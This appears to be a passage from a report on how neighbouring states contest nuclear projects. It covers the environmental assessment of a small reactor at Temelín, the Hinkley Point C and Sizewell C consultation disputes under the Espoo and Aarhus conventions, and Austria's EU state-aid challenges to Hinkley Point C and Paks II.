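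### How an envelope of worst cases works

A developer that has not chosen a design can use the envelope method for its assessment. It takes the least favourable value of each quantity among the designs it is considering, such as the highest water consumption from one and the largest volume of waste from another. It then assesses a hypothetical plant that combines all these values. If the effects of that plant are acceptable, those of any real plant that stays within these values should be acceptable too.

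The limits in the Temelín notice include 500 megawatts of electricity, about 1,500 megawatts of heat, 184 cubic metres of radioactive waste a year before treatment, and 12.5 tonnes of spent fuel a year. ČEZ justified the method by arguing that a plant's environmental effects depend on these quantities and not on the manufacturer's name. The method also helps a company commercially, because it can obtain environmental approval while suppliers are still competing for the contract and need not start again if one withdraws, as might have happened with Nuward.

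Czech authorities have accepted the method for years. *Gutachten über die Auswirkungen des Vorhabens Zwischenlager für abgebrannten Kernbrennstoff am Standort*, a review of plans to enlarge Temelín's spent fuel store, defends the method by citing IAEA guidance. An Austrian objection had called its use for the small reactor absurd.

That goes too far, since the method works well for anything a developer can limit in advance. A regulator can cap the amount of water a plant takes from the Vltava and check the meter. Whether the river can supply all the reactors planned at Temelín during a drought is disputed (ČEZ says its surveys show no obstacle), but this can be investigated without a finished reactor design. Waste is a harder case. Tomic and colleagues suspect that ČEZ derived its figure for spent fuel from the maximum output and not from any real design. They add that fuel of different dimensions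 might not fit into the existing store.

The main difficulty is with accidents. Estimating how much radioactive material would escape requires a safety analysis to establish which systems could fail together, how long the containment would hold and whether material could bypass it. Without that analysis, the developer can choose a figure that looks cautious but cannot show that it is the worst case. Tomic and colleagues warn that an assessment based on such figures would be little more than a "number game". They accept the method for design-basis accidents, which a plant must be able to withstand, particularly for effects close to the site. But even for these accidents, they doubt that anyone can identify the worst combination for a reactor that is still being designed.

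For a severe accident, ČEZ assumed in the notice that the core would melt but the containment would stay intact, so radioactive material could escape only through "microleaks". It based this on a design target that even a core melt should not require evacuation or food restrictions around the plant. This reasoning is close to circular because it treats the designers' goal as evidence of what would happen. Tomic and colleagues note that environmental assessments for large modern reactors still consider early, large releases, even though those reactors have similar targets. They therefore asked ČEZ to model a core melt in which the containment fails early, however unlikely, and to calculate the resulting doses and the contamination of farmland in Austria.

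A rough calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. One megawatt of heat sustained for a day leaves about 0.12 TBq of caesium-137 in the fuel. A core that produces 1,500 megawatts, and whose fuel has been in use for an average of 900 days, would contain about 1,500 × 900 × 0.12 = 162,000 TBq. If 0.1% of this escaped, the release would be about 160 TBq, which is above the level that Finland and Japan class as large. The Czech threshold for a large release is 1%, or about 1,600 TBq. That is as much as fell on Austria after Chernobyl, although only part of such a release would reach Austria. For the same weather and course of events, contamination at the border rises in proportion to the release. Assuming a broken containment instead of microleaks can therefore change the calculated dose by a factor of hundreds or more.

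Tomic and colleagues gave no release or dose figures of their own. They wanted the report to explain how ČEZ chose the accident it analysed, how much radioactive material the fuel, the reactor vessel and the containment would each hold back, and how long the release would last. They also wanted results for a range of weather conditions, with the probability of each level of contamination, because a single calculation for average weather could miss a case where rain falls on Upper Austria as the cloud arrives.

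Two of their recommendations are hard to reconcile. They wrote that a complete assessment was impossible before the safety analysis was finished, but also that modelling an early containment failure would be enough to estimate the doses in Austria. The second statement implies that ČEZ could estimate the consequences now by assuming that a large fraction of the caesium escapes. It cannot yet estimate how likely such a release would be. A neighbouring state needs the estimate of consequences to plan for an emergency, and needs both estimates to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The unfinished design therefore doesn't justify leaving a large release out of the calculations, and it is a good reason to distrust any claim that such a release is practically impossible.

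### What the scoping comments changed

Austria and Germany made many demands that did not depend on postponing the assessment, and several were the same. Both wanted ČEZ to examine how the new unit and the existing reactors could endanger one another. For example, a release from one unit might prevent staff from reaching the others to shut them down safely. Austria also asked about fragments from a broken turbine striking a neighbouring reactor, the effects of worsening weather on a plant designed to run for 60 to 80 years, and the alternative of building no reactor at all. The notice had assumed that if the reactor were not built at Temelín, another site would have to be found for it.

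*Bayerische Stellungnahme zum Scoping-Verfahren* (2025), a letter from Bavaria's environment ministry (StMUV), contains the German demands, which the reactor safety organisation GRS drafted. These included addressing the combined release from several damaged units and the possible transport of nuclear fuel through Germany. Germany also asked whether ČEZ would rely on a provision that allows general exemptions from Czech legal requirements in special cases. This was a good question to ask about a new type of reactor, because such exemptions would weaken any commitment to follow the rules.

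The Czech environment ministry announced the result to neighbouring governments in a letter, *Mitteilung über den Abschluss des Feststellungsverfahrens* (Umweltministerium der Tschechischen Republik, 2025). Its scoping conclusion set out what ČEZ had to take into account in the report, including requirements from Polish, German, Austrian and Slovak comments. Foreign governments therefore influenced the list of topics, but Austria won no concession on timing. The ministry wrote that the developer alone could decide the date of the report, and ČEZ filed it while the British review was still running.

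This left the decision on the most important Austrian recommendation to the company with the strongest interest in rejecting it. Umweltbundesamt's *Environmental Impact Assessment* (2025), an opinion on ČEZ's plan for a second small reactor, at Tušimice, raised the problem of unfinished designs again because the notice for that site presented the same four designs, months after ČEZ had bought its share in one of their makers.

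Smaller requests had more success. The Czech ministry agreed to extend Germany's scoping consultation to 20 January 2025. The 2026 report has one reference design instead of the notice's four, which partly meets the Austrian and German requests for a proper technical description, but ČEZ's own business decision explains this change at least as well as the comments do. Critics remain dissatisfied with the substance. In a press release of 30 November 2026, atomstopp said that the consequences of a severe accident for Austria, the disposal of the waste and the long-term water supply were still unresolved.

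In 2001 Austria had to press for any information on severe accidents, but in 2024 ČEZ undertook from the outset to analyse a core melt and its effects in the nearest neighbouring state. Austrian persistence probably contributed to this change, as did the Fukushima accident and a 2014 amendment to the EU directive on impact assessment, which requires developers to consider a project's vulnerability to major accidents. The dispute is now about how severe an accident to examine.

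### The earlier assessment of Temelín 3 and 4

ČEZ has already taken one reactor project at the site through the whole procedure. In 2008 the Czech Republic notified Austria of plans for two large reactors, Temelín 3 and 4, and Austria commented at every stage. In *KKW Temelin 3 & 4*, Pauritsch, Renner and colleagues set out what ČEZ's report should cover, including severe accidents. After ČEZ submitted the report, Umweltbundesamt warned in *KKW Temelìn 3 & 4* (2010) that a severe accident could affect every Austrian province. It also discussed possible uranium shortages and the plant's indirect greenhouse gas emissions, so the consultation covered the case for nuclear power as well as reactor safety. Umweltbundesamt's *Temelin 3 & 4* (2012) examined the Czech expert review in more than 160 pages.

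Austria thus obtained the procedure it was entitled to, and in January 2013 the Czech ministry approved the project with 90 conditions. ČEZ had again used an envelope, with four candidate designs from American, French, Japanese and Russian-led suppliers, and had not chosen one before the approval. The ministry therefore could not have settled any question that depended on the design, such as how the containment would behave during a core melt. Those questions had to wait for licensing, where Austria has no equivalent right to take part. A decision on the reactor type before the assessment would have prevented this, but the neighbours did not obtain one.

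ČEZ cancelled the tender in April 2014 without choosing a supplier, because power prices were low and the Czech government would not guarantee a price for the electricity. Years of foreign objections had not stopped the project. According to StMUV, Czech authorities extended the environmental approval to January 2025, and in December 2024 the developer applied for another five years. If the ministry agrees, an approval based on a 2010 report could still support reactors in 2030, despite the Fukushima accident and a revision of EU safety law since then. This is a serious disadvantage of the envelope method for neighbours, because an approval that names no reactor does not obviously become outdated when the available reactors change.

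One complaint about this assessment succeeded. Brigitte Artmann, a local politician from Bavaria, told the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee that the Czech authorities had not properly involved the German public. The committee found that Czech law did not ensure that authorities would choose effective ways to notify the people concerned, including those abroad. The parties to the convention endorsed this finding in 2017, but it did not affect the approval.

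Slovakia was more receptive at the scoping stage. Its authorities required an assessment before licensing reactors 3 and 4 at Mochovce to operate, where construction had begun in the 1980s. Umweltbundesamt found that the Slovak environment ministry had included most of Austria's demands in its ruling on what the report must cover. The ministry still approved the project in 2010, and the third reactor began supplying electricity in 2023. In both countries, neighbours had more success with requests to study or explain something than with requests that would have delayed or stopped the project.

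## Hinkley Point C and the neighbours who were not consulted

Unlike the Czech authorities, who notified Austria and Germany before deciding on new reactors at Temelín, the British government notified no other state before it approved Hinkley Point C. The plant, with two large EPR reactors, is on the Somerset coast, about 240 kilometres from Ireland. The government's only contacts with neighbours were informal exchanges with Ireland and Austria. On 19 March 2013 Edward Davey, the energy secretary, granted development consent, the planning permission that large infrastructure projects in England need.

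The government accepted that a severe accident could do great harm but considered one extremely improbable. The Espoo Convention and the EU directive on environmental impact assessment require a host state to notify its neighbours only if significant effects abroad are "likely", and the government concluded that they were not. According to Phoblacht's *Britain’s failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016), an article in an Irish republican newspaper, Britain maintained that the plant's impacts would not reach beyond Somerset and the Severn Estuary.

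### A safety judgement that decided who got a hearing

ONR, the British nuclear regulator, lets a company operate a reactor only if the company shows that a severe accident is very improbable. The government could therefore treat any reactor that satisfied ONR as unlikely to cause harm abroad, which meant it had no duty to notify neighbouring states. The same judgment about acceptable risk thus decided both whether Britain would run the risk and whether people abroad would be consulted about it.

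On this approach, the possibility of an accident could hardly ever trigger notification, because a reactor with a high enough accident risk to count would also be too dangerous to license. The Espoo Convention lists nuclear power stations among the activities it covers, but a modern plant in normal operation has little effect hundreds of kilometres away, so the listing would be of no practical use to most neighbours. It would still help a state just across a border river, which might suffer from warm cooling water or routine discharges.

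The British approach also removes the main opportunity for neighbours to test the host's accident estimate. At Temelín in 2001, Austrian experts were able to dispute the layout of the steam pipes and the Czech figures for core damage because the Czech side had agreed to supply documents and answer questions. Under the British approach, a neighbour would have had to show that the estimate was wrong before it gained the right to examine the analysis behind it.

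### Two readings of "likely"

For Hinkley Point C, Austria's experts put the calculated frequency of accidents with a high release of caesium-137 below 1 in 10 million a year. They still wanted the environmental assessment to cover such accidents, because the contamination could be widespread and long-lasting and could reach Austria.

Two reactors running for 60 years make 120 reactor-years. At 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, the chance of such an accident during the plant's life is 120 × 0.0000001 = 0.000012, or about 1 in 83,000. If "likely" refers to probability alone, the accident is plainly not likely in ordinary English, whether it would spoil one field or close farms in three countries.

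If "likely" covers both the probability and the scale of harm, a lower probability is enough to require notification when the possible harm is greater. If it covers probability alone, a state would, oddly, have to notify its neighbour about a factory with a one-in-ten chance of killing the fish in a border river, but not about a reactor with a small chance of contaminating the neighbour's farmland for decades.

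It is harder to say how the chance of an accident and the damage should be combined. Suppose an accident caused €50 billion of damage abroad, roughly Japan's compensation bill for Fukushima. Multiplying that by the chance of 0.000012 gives an average loss of €600,000 over 60 years. A new motorway near a border could easily do more harm than that, so multiplication does not clearly support the neighbours' case.

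Their case needs a further premise. They could argue that a catastrophe is worse than its average cost suggests, because a society can absorb many small losses more easily than one enormous one. ONR already accepts a similar idea, since it sets a separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more. They could also argue that nobody can check the calculated probability against experience. If the true frequency were a hundred times the calculated figure, the average loss would be €60 million.

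The Espoo Convention covers activities "likely" to cause significant harm across borders but, unlike the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, leaves open whether this includes activities with a small chance of disaster. The bodies that apply the convention had to interpret "likely" themselves, and they disagreed.

### An Taisce in the English courts

An Taisce, the National Trust for Ireland, asked the High Court in London to quash the consent because the government had not consulted the Irish public. Mrs Justice Patterson dismissed the claim in December 2013. The BBC's *An Taisce Hinkley Point nuclear plant challenge fails* reports that the government argued it did not need to consult across the border because it had already dealt with the potentially very severe impact of a nuclear accident.

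The Court of Appeal then gave judgment on 1 August 2014. An Taisce argued that Davey had misunderstood the word "likely". It proposed a test from EU nature conservation law. In a 2004 case about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, the EU's Court of Justice had required an assessment whenever objective information could not exclude a significant effect on a protected site. Nobody can exclude a severe accident at a nuclear plant, so under that test the government would have had to consult Ireland.

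Lord Justice Sullivan, who gave the leading judgment, rejected this. English courts already read "likely" in the directive as meaning a real risk, which is more than a bare possibility but need not be more probable than not. The court applied the same threshold to nuclear accidents despite their scale, and held that Davey had been entitled to find no real risk of significant effects in Ireland.

An Taisce's other objection was to Davey's reliance on the regulator. When he gave consent, ONR had licensed the site and accepted the generic design of the UK EPR, but the company still had to work out much of the detailed and site-specific engineering. An Taisce argued that Davey had made up for this missing detail by assuming that ONR would deal with any problem later, although the directive requires an assessment before consent.

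The judges held that the Secretary of State could take the regulatory system into account. Every large project leaves some details for later, and a planning decision-maker may rely on an expert regulator to control them, provided enough is known at the time to judge the project's likely effects. The Office for Nuclear Regulation had already examined the design closely, and it could refuse permission for later stages of construction and operation if the company failed to satisfy it.

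This division of labour is sensible, since an energy secretary cannot recalculate the strength of a containment. But the government relied on ONR's work to conclude that Ireland need not be consulted, and Ireland had no formal part in that work. The courts reviewed only the lawfulness of Davey's decision and did not make their own estimate of the accident risk, so the judgment is not evidence that the estimate he relied on was right.

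The claim failed at the Supreme Court too, according to the Consultation Institute, a British organisation that promotes good public consultation. The EU's Court of Justice never ruled on what "likely" meant in this case.

### The Espoo committee's inquiry

Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, had taken the same complaint to the Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee. Nick (2019), in *Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) in the Legal and Regulatory Framework*, a presentation for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, explains how such cases proceed. The committee has eight members, each appointed by a different state. It can act on a complaint from a government or open a case itself, most often after receiving information from a campaign group. It meets in private, hears the state concerned and sends it the draft findings for comment. Its procedure is meant to help states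 comply rather than punish them.

The committee opened the Hinkley Point C case on its own initiative because no government had filed a complaint. No government requested an inquiry commission on whether harm was likely, either. The neighbours' case therefore depended on private groups and individuals, even though the convention gives rights mainly to states.

In 2014 the committee told the British government that it had a "profound suspicion of non-compliance", as Energy Voice reported. It summoned a British delegation to a hearing that December, and in March 2016 it found that the United Kingdom had breached the convention. It reasoned that a host state must notify its neighbours unless it can rule out a significant adverse impact on them, and that Britain could not rule out such an impact from a severe accident at a nuclear plant. Years earlier, in a case about a Ukrainian canal in the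 Danube delta, the committee had likewise held that even a low likelihood of significant harm triggered the duty to notify.

This test is close to the one the Court of Appeal rejected in 2014. It goes further than weighing probability against scale, because if the possible harm is large enough, almost any probability meets the test. The committee could apply it without judging the safety of the EPR, which it had neither the staff nor the mandate to do. But the test has no obvious distance limit. Critics said Britain should have notified countries including Norway and Spain.

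The committee recommended that Britain discuss with the states concerned whether notifying them would still be useful. It then asked Britain to suspend work at the site until they had settled this, according to The Independent. EDF, the French state-controlled company behind the project, had received final approval for its £18 billion plant in September 2016. The committee had no power to enforce its request, and work continued.

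### Postponement in Minsk, a vote in Geneva

The committee's findings needed the approval of the meeting of the parties, which took place in Minsk from 13 to 16 June 2017. A single draft decision covered all the compliance cases, including Hinkley Point C, the Ukrainian lifetime extensions and the findings against Belarus over its plant at Ostrovets. The parties could not reach consensus on the draft and postponed all the cases to an extra session.

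Writing for the campaign group Bankwatch, Seman (2017) blamed the EU in *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests*. She said the EU had held closed-door coordination meetings during much of the talks and, under pressure from members with nuclear plants, did not intend to endorse the critical findings. The EU told the meeting that it regretted the delay but understood that it was necessary for consensus, according to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2017).

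Seman overstates the outcome when she writes that the meeting endorsed no decisions, since the parties adopted other decisions. Her account of the EU's influence is more convincing. The EU's 28 members made up well over half of the convention's 44 states, so no compliance decision could pass against their common position. The United Kingdom, still an EU member, could help form the EU's position on its own case.

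The extra session met in Geneva from 5 to 7 February 2019. The parties had separated the cases into eight decisions on individual compliance questions and one on compliance in general, so that a dispute over one decision no longer blocked the rest. According to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019), they adopted most of the session's decisions by consensus. They voted only on the decisions on Hinkley Point C and Ostrovets, and both received the required three-quarters majority.

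The EU had obtained amendments first. According to the Council's note, it was cautious because the EU directive on impact assessment puts the convention into EU law, so how the convention's bodies interpret a word can affect what the same word means in the directive. A broad reading of "likely" in Geneva could therefore have affected many kinds of project across the EU. The session recalled that its decisions bind all parties, but by then Hinkley Point C had been under construction for more than two years.

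### Sylvia Kotting-Uhl's complaint under the Aarhus Convention

Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a Green member of the German parliament, complained in 2013 to the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee (case ACCC/C/2013/91). The convention requires authorities to inform "the public concerned" about a project early and effectively, which includes people with an interest in the decision as well as those likely to be affected by it. Kotting-Uhl argued that this public included Germans and that Britain had done nothing to inform them. Her case did not depend on whether Britain had to notify Germany.

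The committee adopted its findings on 19 June 2017, three days after the Minsk meeting ended. It held that Britain had broken the convention by not giving the German public a reasonable chance to learn about the project and take part. When authorities decide who is concerned by a nuclear plant, they must consider how large the effects of an accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small", as quoted in the Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*. The committee recommended that Britain clearly require this in its legal framework.

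A parallel complaint accused Germany of failing to ensure that its own citizens could participate, but the committee found no breach. Ireland stayed out of both cases, and a minister told the Irish parliament in July 2017 that it was not a party to the proceedings (Oireachtas, 2017).

The parties to the Aarhus Convention endorsed the finding against Britain in September 2017. By then two treaty bodies had rejected a test based on probability alone. Their agreement carries some weight because they were interpreting treaties that impose different duties, but neither body's findings bind English courts.

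### The British defence

The British government never accepted that it had breached the Espoo Convention. Its strongest argument is that the convention says "likely" and not "possible", a word that would hardly limit the duty if a host had to notify every state it could not prove to be safe. The same reasoning could apply to dams and chemical plants, whose worst accidents are also rare and severe. Britain's courts had examined the issue and found the decision lawful.

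After the Aarhus finding, the energy ministry also pointed to its domestic procedure, saying there had been extensive public consultation before the consent. A spokeswoman was confident that the plant would have "no significant adverse effect on the environment of any other country". EDF said it had carried out all the impact assessments the project required.

The argument from the text is serious, and someone judging by the wording alone would probably side with the Court of Appeal. It is less persuasive given the convention's purpose. Consultation lets a neighbour question the host's assessment before the host decides. If that assessment can cancel the consultation, the neighbour loses this opportunity in the cases where an error would do it the most harm. The reference to public consultation does not answer the complaint, since people in Germany could not comment on a project that nobody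 had told them about.

### The offer of talks and the change at Sizewell

On 28 July 2017, six weeks after the Minsk meeting, the British energy ministry, BEIS, offered Germany talks. In a letter to the German environment ministry, *Espoo Implementation Committee Recommendations* (2017), BEIS gave Germany 12 weeks to consult its public and comment on the plant's possible effects abroad. It promised to publish a summary of the responses and to answer any substantial issues. If scientific evidence showed that significant effects abroad were likely, it would look at how the regulatory system might address them. BEIS also denied any breach of the convention.

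The offer also went to other countries. The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS, posted a translation of the letter's annex. *Hinkley Point C Espoo grensoverschrijdende inspraak* (2017) describes the annex as material for further dialogue with states that had asked for it. The annex names the non-technical summary of the environmental statement as the most relevant document, but a summary for lay readers is a poor basis for an expert challenge to an accident analysis. The offer also came more than four years after the consent, which the ministry did not promise to reconsider.

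Construction continued. ONR's assessment report *LC 19(4) Consent* recommended letting the company begin installing the first reactor's pressure vessel, and workers installed it in December 2024. By November 2025, workers were installing and commissioning the first control cabinets on the site, according to ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026). Austria's separate court challenge to the plant's subsidies did not stop construction either.

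The Espoo committee's findings on Hinkley Point C had more effect on the next plant, Sizewell C, which is to have two reactors of the same type on the Suffolk coast. Britain notified other states of the project on 31 October 2019, before the company had applied for consent. The Planning Inspectorate, which examines applications for large projects, wrote in its *Notification in relation to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment* (2019) that the secretary of state had decided to notify them "irrespective" of whether significant effects were likely. It cited the committee's findings as a reason.

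The letter nevertheless repeated that the secretary of state had examined the project and considered significant effects abroad unlikely. Britain thus treated its neighbours as if the committee's reading were correct, but did not adopt it.

| | Hinkley Point C | Sizewell C |
|---|---|---|
| British view of significant effects abroad | Not likely | Not likely |
| First formal offer to consult neighbours | More than four years after consent | Before the application for consent |
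| Time to comment | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Consent | March 2013 | July 2022 |

The consultation followed with the Planning Inspectorate's *Information in relation to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment* (2020), a letter of 8 July that also cited Britain's obligations under the Aarhus Convention. Foreign governments had until 19 August to send comments from their authorities and public. Governments and individuals abroad could also register as interested parties by 30 September, which gave them the same opportunity as the British public to take part in the project's examination.

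Austria took part in the assessment. Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application for the Sizewell C* notes that Ireland held a nationwide consultation and was told on 20 July 2022 that consent had been granted.

Sizewell also gives some evidence of the practical burden of notifying everyone. The six weeks for foreign comments ended before registration closed for the British public and before the examination began, so consulting the neighbours need not have delayed the decision. The burden was in staff time and translation, and it fell partly on the neighbours, who had to read a very large application in English during the summer.

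The new practice is less secure than a legal duty. The Aarhus committee had recommended a clear requirement, but both Sizewell letters presented the invitation as the secretary of state's decision. The policy they describe covers new nuclear power stations and does not mention extensions of existing ones. A later government could return to the approach of 2013 without contradicting anything Britain has said about the word "likely", and its neighbours would again have to raise the question in Geneva.

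## Austria's court cases against nuclear subsidies

Although Austria could not contest Hinkley Point C's licence in an EU court, it could contest the plant's state aid. In July 2015 it sued the European Commission for approving the British aid, and in 2018 it brought a similar case over Hungary's aid to Paks II, a Russian-designed plant. It lost the Hinkley Point C case in 2020 but won the Paks II case in September 2025, when the court found that the Commission had not properly checked how Hungary chose the builder.

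### Why Austria sued over money

National regulators license reactors under national law, and the EU's courts cannot annul their decisions. A neighbouring member state could sue the host state for breaking EU law but, as at Temelín, it would struggle to find a safety rule specific enough to prove a breach.

State aid is public money or guarantees for a business. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids it in principle where it distorts competition and trade between member states, but allows exceptions that the Commission approves before the state grants the aid. Because the approval is an act of an EU institution, any member state has a little over two months to ask the EU courts to annul it, and need not prove that the decision affects it. Private objectors must prove that it affects them. In 2016 the courts dismissed a case against the Hinkley aid by Greenpeace Energy,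 a German electricity cooperative, without examining its arguments, because the approval did not affect the cooperative individually.

Funding is also the weak point of many new nuclear projects. ČEZ's tender for Temelín 3 and 4 ended because the project lacked a price guarantee, not because of foreign objections. The Austrian government's programme for 2025 to 2029 requires it to oppose every form of support for nuclear power, and the environment minister, Norbert Totschnig (2025), promised to do so in a written answer to parliament.

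In *Rechtliche Schritte gegen die nukleare Renaissance*, a presentation for the Austrian environmental group GLOBAL 2000, Lorenz (2026) credits campaigners with preventing a general exemption for state aid for nuclear power in 2013. The Commission therefore examines each project separately, and a member state can challenge each approval.

### The British aid package

The British government offered three kinds of support to NNB Generation, the EDF subsidiary that was to operate Hinkley Point C, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the final judgment, *The Court of Justice confirms the Commission decision approving United Kingdom aid* (2020).

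- A "contract for difference" stabilises the price the plant earns for its electricity.
- A separate agreement compensates the investors if the plant has to close early on political grounds.
- A credit guarantee covers the bonds that NNB Generation was to issue, so that lenders get their money even if the company cannot pay.

The contract for difference runs for 35 years at a price of £92.50 per megawatt-hour in 2012 money. If the market price is £50, the operator receives the missing £42.50, and if it is £120, the operator pays back £27.50. Two reactors of 1,630 megawatts each, running 90% of the time, would generate about 25.7 million megawatt-hours a year, so the support at a market price of £50 would come to about £1.1 billion annually. A company funded by a compulsory charge on all electricity suppliers makes the payments, so British consumers ultimately bear the cost.

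The compensation agreement is the part that most directly affects neighbouring states, because it would be more expensive for a later British government to close the plant for political reasons, which could include pressure from abroad.

The Commission approved the package on 8 October 2014, after an investigation of almost ten months. It had first obtained a higher fee for the credit guarantee, which cut the subsidy by more than £1 billion, and a larger public share of any unexpectedly high profits. The changes reduced what the public might pay for the plant but did not affect its safety.

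### Common interest, market failure and proportion

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed Austria's case on 12 July 2018 (case T-356/15). Austria appealed on points of law to the Court of Justice, which dismissed the appeal on 22 September 2020 (case C-594/18 P).

Austria argued that aid must serve an interest common to the EU's members and that a new nuclear plant could not. The General Court ruled that Britain could treat developing nuclear power as being in the public interest even if some other members rejected it, according to the nuclear news agency NucNet. The trade publication Power Technology reported that the judges also linked this objective to Euratom's goal of facilitating nuclear investment.

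On appeal, the Court of Justice rejected the premise of Austria's argument, that the aid itself must pursue a common objective. It held that aid of this kind has to meet only two conditions. It must be intended to facilitate the development of an economic activity, and it must not harm trading conditions "to an extent contrary to the common interest". The treaty's wording supports this reading, since a neighbouring provision on important European projects requires a common interest, while the one the Commission used for Hinkley Point C mentions it only as a limit on harm to trade. After the 2020 ruling, no member state could defeat this kind of aid by showing that much of Europe rejects nuclear power.

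Austria also denied that there was a market failure, where private investors would not build a worthwhile plant on their own. The General Court accepted the Commission's view that state support was necessary because, as EUbusiness reported, the market offered no suitable financial instruments or other contracts. A reactor takes years to build and then decades to earn back its cost, and few private buyers will fix an electricity price for that long. The Court of Justice added that a market failure can be a reason to approve aid, but that aid may be lawful without one.

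Austria and the Commission also disagreed about which economic activity the aid was meant to develop. The Commission had defined the activity as nuclear generation and looked for harm in the electricity market. Austria objected that this was special treatment for nuclear power, because the Commission assessed aid for renewables against the whole electricity market. The definition matters because a subsidy for a reactor obviously develops nuclear generation. If the activity were electricity generation in general, it would be natural to ask whether the same money could buy more power elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that nuclear generation was an economic activity in its own right.

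Austria's claim that the aid was disproportionate, or more than its purpose required, failed for a related reason. The General Court had measured the aid against Britain's need for electricity, and the Court of Justice confirmed that Britain was free to choose the mix of sources to meet it. Power Technology reports that Austria had not disproved the Commission's statement that it was "unrealistic" to expect a comparable amount of wind power to be built in the same time.

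That forecast now looks less accurate in one respect. The General Court of the European Union's press release, *The General Court confirms the decision by which the Commission approved* (2018), gave 2023 as the expected start date for Hinkley Point C. The plant was still under construction in 2026. Between 2014 and 2023, the yearly output of British wind farms rose by about 50 million megawatt-hours, roughly twice what the plant would produce in a year. The Commission could still answer that Britain was planning much of that wind power anyway and that wind farms produce little on calm days.

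Austria's more technical objections failed too. It described the price guarantee as operating aid, meaning aid for a company's ordinary running costs, which the Commission normally may not approve. Both courts held that the label did not matter if the aid met the treaty's conditions. Austria also pointed out that the reactor technology was not new, but the General Court held that the rules do not require innovation.

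### Environmental law applies to nuclear aid

Austria relied on four principles of EU environmental policy: protection of the environment, precaution, "polluter pays" and sustainability. Precaution allows authorities to act against a serious danger before the science is certain, and "polluter pays" means that whoever causes environmental damage should pay for it. The General Court held that the Euratom Treaty kept EU environmental law out of the nuclear sector, so the Commission did not have to apply that law.

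The Court of Justice called this an error of law. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) reproduces the main passages in its database entry *CJEU Case C-594/18 P / Judgment*. The Commission must check whether the subsidised activity breaks EU environmental rules, and if it does, must reject the aid "without any other form of examination". The judges supported this by citing their own 2009 decision on Temelín, which had not helped Upper Austria.

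Austria won this point but lost the case. The judges held that the four principles Austria relied on could not rule out aid for a nuclear plant "in all circumstances", because the treaty leaves each member state free to choose its energy sources, including nuclear power. Austria's argument was too general to succeed. If precaution alone were enough to block this aid, it would also block aid for every reactor in the EU, and the judges were unlikely to read the treaty's energy article that way.

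Lexxion's *The Common European Interest and the Environmental Impact of State Aid* (2020) concludes that environmental harm counts against state aid when the aid directly violates EU law. A neighbouring state could use this in a later case by pointing to a specific breach. For example, the directive on environmental impact assessment requires a host state to consult its neighbours about some projects, and a host that ignored this duty might put its aid at risk. This argument would have been hard to make for Hinkley Point C, because the English courts had found the failure to consult neighbours lawful.

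### Harm to trade and harm to neighbours

The Court of Justice held that once the Commission is satisfied that the project breaks no environmental rule, it has to weigh only the aid's negative effects on competition and on trade between member states. Under state aid law, the Commission must therefore consider the business that Austrian power companies might lose to a subsidised competitor, but not the risk that fallout could reach Austrian farmland.

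The Commission had accepted the aid as necessary, which implies that Hinkley Point C would not be built without it. On that view, the subsidy brings about both the plant's electricity and its accident risk, yet the Commission may count the electricity in the plant's favour and leave out the risk.

A good answer to this objection is that it would make little sense to protect neighbours only from subsidised reactors. A company that could pay for a reactor without help would need no Commission approval, although its reactor would be just as dangerous to people abroad. The Commission's competition officials are also not qualified to judge a reactor's containment or core damage frequency. But this answer assumes that neighbours can have the risk examined elsewhere, and they had no such opportunity before Hinkley Point C received consent.

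The court ordered Austria to pay the Commission's costs of the appeal as well as its own.

### Why Austria won over Paks II

The existing Paks plant is on the Danube, 100 kilometres south of Budapest. A speaker in the Nationalrat (2026), the lower house of Austria's parliament, put it 200 kilometres from the Austrian border. The plant has four Soviet-designed reactors, which started up between 1982 and 1987. In early 2014 Hungary and Russia agreed that Russian companies would build two larger ones beside them. Russia offered to lend €10 billion, and Hungary was to add €2.5 billion from its own budget.

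Hungary planned to pay for the reactors and give them free to a state-owned company, MVM Paks II. It awarded the construction contract to a Russian company, Nizhny Novgorod Engineering, without inviting other bids. The Commission approved the aid on 6 March 2017. Austria challenged the approval, and the General Court dismissed the case on 30 November 2022, holding that the Commission had to check only compliance with the rules on state aid.

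Austria appealed. The Court of Justice held a hearing in November 2024, and Advocate General Laila Medina recommended annulment in February 2025. On 11 September 2025, the Court set aside the lower court's judgment and annulled the Commission's approval (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-59/23 P).

The judges' main reason was the missing tender, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court of Justice annuls the Commission’s decision to approve aid* (2025). When the Commission examines aid, it must also consider breaches of other EU law that arise from the aid's purpose or from something "inextricably linked" to it. The aid consisted of two finished reactors, which Hungary could not provide without the construction contract. The Commission therefore had to check whether Hungary had been allowed to award that contract without a tender.

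The judges also explained that procurement matters to state aid because competing bids can change a plant's price and characteristics, and so the size of the advantage its owner receives. For instance, if a tender had produced an equivalent plant for €10 billion instead of €12.5 billion, Hungary could have given MVM Paks II that plant using €2.5 billion less public money.

As a fallback, the Commission relied on proceedings it had opened against Hungary in 2015 over the direct award. It had later closed them, satisfied that the award was lawful, and its aid decision referred to that outcome. The judges found this insufficient because a reader of the decision could not tell why the award was lawful. They did not rule that Hungary had broken the procurement rules.

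Austria had also complained, unsuccessfully, about the lack of a tender for Hinkley Point C. According to an EUbusiness report, the General Court had held that the measures were "a mere subsidy" and not a purchase, since they did not entitle Britain to demand that NNB Generation build the plant or supply electricity. Hungary, by contrast, was ordering two reactors. Austria lost one case and won the other because the two governments had arranged the financing differently, not because one plant was more dangerous to Austrians.

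### Hungary after the ruling

No further appeal was possible. Hungarian Conservative's *Energy or Energy Crisis?*, a magazine article on the ruling, notes that it imposed no direct obligation on Hungary but required the Commission to resume examining the aid. The Commission must prohibit the aid if it finds the direct award unlawful. Otherwise, it can approve the aid again with better reasons, and Austria can challenge that decision too.

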